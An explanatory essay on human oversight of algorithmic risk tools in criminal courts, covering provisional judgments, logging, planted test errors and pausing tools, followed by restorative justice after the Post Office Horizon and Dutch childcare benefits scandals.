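A letter appointing someone to oversee an AI system should state how many hours a week the job takes, what the overseer may stop without permission, and who hears the complaint if a manager interferes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm anyone's career, even where the organisation measures how fast people work. A court could check this by comparing how it treats staff who raise many problems with how it treats those who raise none.

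### What should the judge write down, and when?

A judge could record a provisional view before seeing the recommendation. The software would hide the score until the judge had entered "release" or "detain" and a sentence explaining why. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which participants read testimonies and judged a legal case. When the AI's assessment was wrong, the judgments of people who decided before seeing it were closer to what the testimonies indicated than those of people who decided afterwards. When the assessment was right, seeing it first appeared to help in one experiment, but there was no significant difference in the larger one.

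These results compare the first group's initial view with the second group's informed one. If a judge writes "release", sees a high score and switches to "detain", the only benefit of the exercise is that an appeal court can see the switch and ask about it. Across many cases, the notes would also show a court how often people changed their view after seeing a score, which a rate of agreement cannot show. According to the EDPS, an outside audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the officers had recorded provisional views, the auditors could have separated those who already agreed with the tool from those who changed their view to match it.

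The note would not have protected Daniel Marsh. His judge would have formed the provisional view from the merged record, which included the robbery, and might well have written "detain" before seeing the score. Hiding the score prevents the formula from influencing the judge, but the judge still relies on the data. The remedy is for the judge to ask him about the record first.

The judge should also give written reasons, whether following a recommendation or rejecting it. Kentucky required an explanation only from judges who departed from the recommendation, which made agreement the easier choice. Requiring reasons in both cases removes this difference, but judges may respond with stock phrases such as "I have considered the score together with all the circumstances", which could be used in any case. A better rule would require the judge to cite one fact from the hearing that supports the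 result and one that counts against it, since a judge cannot copy those from the previous case.

For the most serious decisions, a second person could judge the case without knowing what the first had decided. The EDPS notes that this prevents the first judgement from influencing the second, as it may when a reviewer only confirms a colleague's decision. Two full reviews cost about twice as much as one, so a court might keep them for cases where the judge switched to the tool's recommendation. Both reviewers would still need to check whose record they were reading.

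### Logs and disclosure

A useful log would let a stranger reconstruct the case a year later. For a risk score, it should include the version of the tool, the input data, the result, and when the judge recorded a view and opened the score. For a draft ruling, it should also include the instructions to the model, the draft and the judge's changes.

The AI Act will require less than this. Under Article 12, providers must build high-risk systems that automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric identification systems, so a court could probably comply without keeping a judge's edits. Six months is also too short for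 criminal justice. OxRec's formulas were the wrong way round for more than seven years, and anyone trying to find the affected cases would need logs from the beginning. Courts should keep logs for as long as somebody can reopen the case.

The merge itself falls under a different law. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires authorities to log when they consult, disclose, alter, combine or erase personal data in automated systems. But they have to identify the person involved, as far as possible, only when data is consulted or disclosed. The log might show that the two Marsh records became one at 14:10 on a Tuesday without showing who approved it. If a records office wants someone to answer for merges, it has to add that person's name itself.

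Logs can show that a judge had a document open for six minutes, but not that the judge read it. They also threaten the secrecy of deliberations, and a judge may hesitate to try out a tentative view if the parties could later quote it. A court could seal the tentative views and edits, and let only an appeal court or a disciplinary body open them.

The defendant should see the data behind the score before the hearing. Marsh would need only a one-page list of his supposed convictions to notice a robbery in a city he has never visited. This check takes less effort than any other, but it can still fail if he cannot read well, has no lawyer or gets the page two minutes before the hearing. The page would also show him another man's criminal record, so the court should ask him to return it once someone has corrected the mistake.

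### Planting errors and stopping the tool

These records show what people did, but not whether they would have caught a mistake. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. A court could pass an inspection with every form in order and still miss most errors.

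Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert the image of a fictional weapon into the scan of a real bag, and the screener finds out immediately whether they spotted it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. A court could put mock files among the real ones, some with a merged record or an invented precedent, and reveal the test before the judge issues an order. The court must never alter a real defendant's data.

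The court would need a lot of mock files. A judge who catches six of ten planted errors might catch anywhere from about 26% to 88% of such errors in the long run. For a judge who catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Few judges will sit through 100 tests, so the results are more useful for evaluating a court's procedures than for ranking its judges. The files should also include sound recommendations, to show how often judges reject them. To protect judges' independence, individual results should go to the judge, not to whoever decides on promotions.

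Finding a fault helps only if somebody can stop the tool. Article 26(5) of the AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. People can still disagree about how much evidence is enough, and an official who has promised savings will usually want more. A court could set the threshold beforehand, for instance by deciding to pause the tool after three merged records in a month or after any untested version change.

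The Dutch probation services paused OxRec only after outside inspectors had criticised it. Pausing a tool is easier if the court can work without it, so the court should occasionally hold a day of hearings without scores. After any pause, someone also has to search the logs for people the tool has already affected, because preventing new errors would not get Marsh out of jail.

### How many errors get through?

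Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. If judges catch 60% of the 50 errors, they correct 30 and miss 20. If the court then cuts the time for each review from ten minutes to four, judges catch only 30% of the errors. The table also assumes that judges wrongly reject 2% of the 950 sound recommendations in both cases. All the figures are invented.

| | Ten minutes each | Four minutes each |
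|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 167 hours | 67 hours |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations left standing | 20 | 35 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 19 | 19 |
| Total wrong results | 39 | 54 |

The court saves 100 hours and lets through 15 more of the tool's errors. It also ends up with more wrong results than the 50 the tool would have produced without review. Real reviewers may do better or worse than this, but according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate.

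Hurried reviewers may not know how best to use their time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the system tended to mark wrongly. A judge can't skip a defendant, but can spend longer on those whose records show a recent merge.

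Preventing errors often takes less work than catching them. If the records office confirmed doubtful merges by hand and this reduced the tool's wrong recommendations from 50 to 30, judges with four minutes per case would leave 21 uncorrected, almost as few as judges with ten minutes did before. With ten minutes, they would leave 12. The official who sets the timetable is choosing how many errors are likely to remain, and should have to sign an estimate of the number under each option before the first hearing.

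## Can restorative justice repair harm done through an automated decision?

Some mistakes will get past a court's checks, however it divides them up. In the burglary case, the burglar owes the householder an apology for breaking in, but if another man's conviction mistakenly kept him in jail for eleven weeks, somebody owes him an apology too. A restorative process usually begins with a person who admits causing the harm, but here the records officer, the clerk, the judge and the software company could each truthfully say that they caused only part of it.

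An organisation can do some of what a single wrongdoer would do, such as admitting what happened and answering questions, and it can pay for repairs that an individual employee could not afford. In Britain, a national programme that began in April 2026 lets people harmed by the Post Office's Horizon software ask for meetings with the organisations involved. No results seem to have been published yet, so the programme is better evidence of what victims want than of what the meetings achieve.

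### How Horizon's figures led to convictions

Horizon was accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it to the government-owned Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many branches, entered each sale, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. Bugs sometimes made that figure too high, so money seemed to be missing when nobody had taken any.

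The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference. Some paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew didn't match the cash in the branch, because they could not keep trading otherwise. The Post Office could then prosecute them for false accounting without proof of theft. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted.

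People made all of these decisions. Auditors counted the cash, investigators questioned the sub-postmasters, lawyers chose to prosecute, and judges and juries convicted. But they all relied on the same figure, and each additional person did very little to check it.

In 2019, after a group led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds of convictions. That year, Paul Patterson, then Fujitsu's head in Europe, admitted to MPs that "we did help the Post Office in their prosecutions of subpostmasters", according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu to cut UK jobs as Post Office scandal fallout hits sales* (2024).

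### What the inquiry recommended, and what followed

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. It covers the scandal's human impact and compensation. The last of its 19 recommendations, reprinted in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Recommendations*, gave the business department, Fujitsu and the Post Office until 31 October 2025 to publish a report on any restorative justice programme they had agreed, or on any steps they had taken towards one.

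The recommendation was modest. The three organisations could have met it by describing a few preliminary talks, and it left open who should attend meetings and what they should offer. However, it explicitly defined "Fujitsu" as both the British subsidiary and its Japanese parent company.

The three replied on the day of the deadline. In the Department for Business and Trade's *Joint statement on restorative justice* (2025), they apologised again and conceded that a general apology was "nowhere near sufficient". Fujitsu's British subsidiary signed the statement but its parent company did not, although some victims particularly wanted to meet the head of the parent company.

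By then the three organisations had commissioned the Restorative Justice Council, a specialist body, to ask victims what they wanted. The Council heard from 145 people at sessions the organisations did not attend. After a pilot, it launched the national programme. According to the Post Office's *Restorative Justice Council launches national, independent programme for Horizon Scandal* (2026), sub-postmasters and their families can meet representatives, exchange letters through a facilitator, or talk to a trained listener. The programme also covers people harmed by Capture, an earlier accounting system.

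The three organisations share the cost, initially for up to five years, and the Restorative Justice Council runs the programme independently. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade described the programme as fully operational in *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### Who should sit in the room?

*Rebuilding Trust* (Simon, 2025) reports that the victims wanted to meet current executives, the investigators they called "interrogators", and the area managers who had forced them out of their branches. They also wanted to meet ministers, judges who had sentenced them, and barristers who had advised them to plead guilty. Above all, they wanted to meet people who would accept responsibility instead of deflecting it.

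These people could offer very different things.

| Who attends | What they could explain | What they could promise | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Why they didn't believe the sub-postmaster | Very little | May refuse, or may fear prosecution |
| Engineer | What the software got wrong, and whom they told | Very little | May know the bug but nothing about this branch |
| Current chief executive | What the organisation has changed | Money, corrections and access to files | May have joined after the harm |
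| Minister | What the government knew and did | Public money and proposals for new laws | May soon leave the job |

A change of Post Office minister illustrates the last difficulty. Blair McDougall held the post when he welcomed the programme in March 2026, but Kate Dearden held it by October.

No one listed in the table can both explain the original decision and promise full repair. A meeting therefore probably needs two people from the organisation, one who was involved in the decision and one with written authority to make commitments. The facilitator should find out beforehand what the second person may agree to without consulting anyone. If that person may not agree to anything alone, the victim should know before deciding whether to come. In the burglary case, the man might meet the records officer who approved the merge and a court official who can pay him and have every copy of his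 record corrected.

**Can an institution apologise?** An institution can admit the facts, accept responsibility and put things right. When the Post Office, in its own name, accused sub-postmasters of stealing, many of their neighbours believed it. A public apology from the Post Office could withdraw that accusation, but one investigator's private remorse could not. Because an institution cannot feel remorse, a sceptic would see its apology as little more than a press release. The victims in Simon's report asked for both public apologies that would clear their names and personal ones, which suggests that neither can replace the other.

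Some of them suspected that organisations avoid direct apologies because an apology would admit guilt. This is a weak excuse for an organisation facing a negligence claim in England and Wales, where a 2006 law provides that an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. An individual facing prosecution has a much better reason to stay silent. Police are focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* from 30 November and 1 December 2026. Lawyers for the investigators and engineers with the most to explain may be the least willing to let their clients attend.

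Software cannot take the place of the people responsible in a restorative meeting. *Restorative Justice in Artificial Intelligence Crimes* (Hadzi and Roio, 2019) discusses restorative justice for a hypothetical AI that is conscious and can feel shame. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was not conscious and could not feel shame. A language model could write a moving apology, but it could not tell a sub-postmaster why people had believed a computer instead of her.

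### Why some victims hold back

Some of the people in Simon's report had already met representatives of Fujitsu and the Post Office and were disappointed. They felt the meetings mainly served the organisations, whose representatives were reluctant to answer questions. Others did not want to meet anyone and thought a formal public admission, along with charitable donations made out of remorse, might mean more. Several suspected the Post Office of hidden motives and saw meetings with the government as public relations.

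Small details also affected the victims' trust. One woman's compensation letter arrived in the same style of envelope as the letter about her prosecution. The victims wanted neutral venues such as hotels, no legal jargon, and an offer that would stay open until they were ready.

They also suggested keeping lawyers out of the meetings, and Simon cites research in support. This would make conversation easier, but it is risky for anyone still negotiating compensation with the organisation. If a sub-postmaster says "I've more or less recovered" to be polite, the organisation might later quote her in the negotiations. She should be able to take legal advice before the meeting, and the organisation should agree not to use anything she says there against her claim.

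These views come from people who chose to take part. Victims who refuse any project paid for by the Post Office and Fujitsu would probably not have come to a listening session, so the report may understate how many reject such a project. The Restorative Justice Council also went on to run the programme it helped design, so it had some interest in finding demand for one.

The sessions uncovered harm that a criminal appeal would miss. The daughter of a convicted sub-postmaster gave up a gap year to help her parents find a home. She is now 41 and has paid their mortgage since she was 21. She had no conviction of her own to quash, but she could ask questions and receive an apology in a restorative meeting. The government has also opened a compensation scheme for family members and expects to start processing claims early in 2027.

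### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. It often demanded that families repay all their childcare benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families lost their homes.

This scandal did involve a learning algorithm, a risk model that scored benefit applications from 2013. Staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* criticised the model for treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and noted that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. But the model only helped to choose whom to check. Many parents would have suffered even without it, because officials and courts read the law as requiring full repayment, and a separate anti-fraud team pursued all the clients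 of certain childminding agencies.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That month, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity from prosecution. Parents recognised as victims can receive at least €30,000, but many have waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

The closest thing to a restorative process is a scheme run by the foundation (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, roughly "equal and dignified recovery". A parent tells someone from the foundation the whole story, and this account becomes the basis for calculating further compensation. The scheme gives the parent a hearing, but it centres on the parent and the foundation rather than on a meeting with the officials who demanded the money.

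The British programme, by contrast, keeps its meetings separate from compensation. The Dutch approach spares people from telling a painful story twice, but a parent whose payment depends on the story may feel pressure to leave out anything hopeful. People can speak more freely under the British approach, but an organisation can be kind in the meeting and still fight the claim.

In 2021 the Dutch district courts and the highest administrative court acknowledged harm in another way, by reviewing their own rulings and admitting that they had not protected parents well enough. Such reviews may suit courts better than sending a judge to a meeting, because judges cannot easily discuss or bargain over their past rulings. However, the reviews do not give individual parents answers about their own cases.

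### Harm that criminal law cannot reach

*Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Canato, 2025) proposes restorative justice as a general response to harm caused by AI. Canato first argues that it is hard to prove anyone's guilt beyond reasonable doubt when many people built and used an opaque system. Punishing a developer may also be unfair and may leave the design flaw in place.

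Canato would reserve criminal law for clear cases of personal fault and add two other responses. Organisations that break safety standards would face strict liability outside criminal law, so a victim would not need to prove that anyone was careless, or perhaps even that the breach caused the harm. Victims, developers, organisations and regulators would also meet to discuss what went wrong. Victims might get an explanation, an apology and a commitment to fix the system, and the organisation might pay for work on biased training data.

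Canato thinks restorative justice is especially useful for "permitted risk", the danger that remains after everyone has taken the required precautions. The tool that overstates the risk of people who have recently moved house could be an example. If nobody could have foreseen the flaw, there is nobody to punish, but a man jailed because of it could still get an explanation at a meeting. The court service would have to acknowledge that its decision had hurt him and that it had a duty to help, but it would not have to claim that anyone was to blame.

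The proposal is weakest in the same cases. If the organisation has followed all the standards, the strict liability that Canato describes may not apply. Because a restorative process is voluntary, the man could then depend on the goodwill of the organisation that jailed him. A right to compensation that does not depend on fault would protect him better, with the meeting as an addition. Canato also offers no examples of restorative meetings after AI harm, so the proposal remains theoretical.

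Horizon, by contrast, may have culprits. Police are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, though Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* (2026) predicts no trials before 2027 or 2028. Treating the scandal as a harm with no culprit would have suited the organisations well, so somebody has to establish whether there is a culprit before choosing the response. Canato's suggestion that dialogue could uncover the causes seems optimistic, because the facts about Horizon emerged mainly through litigation and an inquiry that could compel people to produce documents and testify. In the earlier meetings, victims could not get their questions answered.

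### Could organisations use it to escape?

An organisation might use restorative justice to buy forgiveness. Fujitsu pays for the listening service and a share of the wider programme. Patterson told MPs in January 2024 that the company was "morally obligated" to contribute to the costs of the scandal. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses* reports that more than two years later it had paid nothing towards compensation. In a hearing transcript published by UK Parliament, a committee chair complained that Fujitsu had set aside nothing in its accounts for a contribution, and Patterson replied that it remained committed to redress. The public has paid the compensation, which had reached about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026.

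According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2026), the government treats Fujitsu's funding of the programme as separate from its contribution to compensation, which they will agree after the inquiry ends. This is a useful safeguard if it means that Fujitsu cannot deduct the programme's cost from what it owes victims. Refusing Fujitsu's money until it pays compensation would mostly hurt people who want the service now, and some victims specifically wanted Fujitsu to fund it instead of taxpayers. But the company should have no say in who receives help. Simon proposed a fund for counselling, training and similar costs, with a committee to approve the larger payments. The committee would include representatives of all three organisations, although victims had said that the Post Office and Fujitsu should pay for the programme without overseeing it.

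Confidentiality creates a different problem. Suppose an engineer admits in a private meeting that he reported a bug years before a sub-postmaster's trial. Other people convicted because of the same bug need to know this. A facilitator who must keep the admission secret withholds evidence from them, but other engineers may say nothing if they know the facilitator must pass it on. The conflict is smaller when investigators have already established the facts. An organisation could also publish a full account of the software's faults before any meetings begin, so that confidentiality covers only what happened between the participants.

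Restorative justice could also become a cheap substitute for compensation and punishment. The victims in Simon's report insisted that it must come in addition to both, and the Restorative Justice Council's *RJC publishes second Horizon report shaped by those harmed* (2026) likewise rules out using it to replace the courts or the compensation schemes. But Hyde's *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (2026) describes the claims process as slow and adversarial. A victim can receive a sincere apology from one part of an organisation while another part disputes her losses.

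Horizon's victims have had a public inquiry, a police investigation and years of press attention. A man jailed because of one merged record has none of these, and a court service might offer him a meeting because it costs less than compensation. The service should first correct his record, show him what the logs contain and pay what it owes him, whether or not he agrees to meet anyone. He may then want to ask the records officer how the error happened, or he may prefer to take the money and have no further contact.
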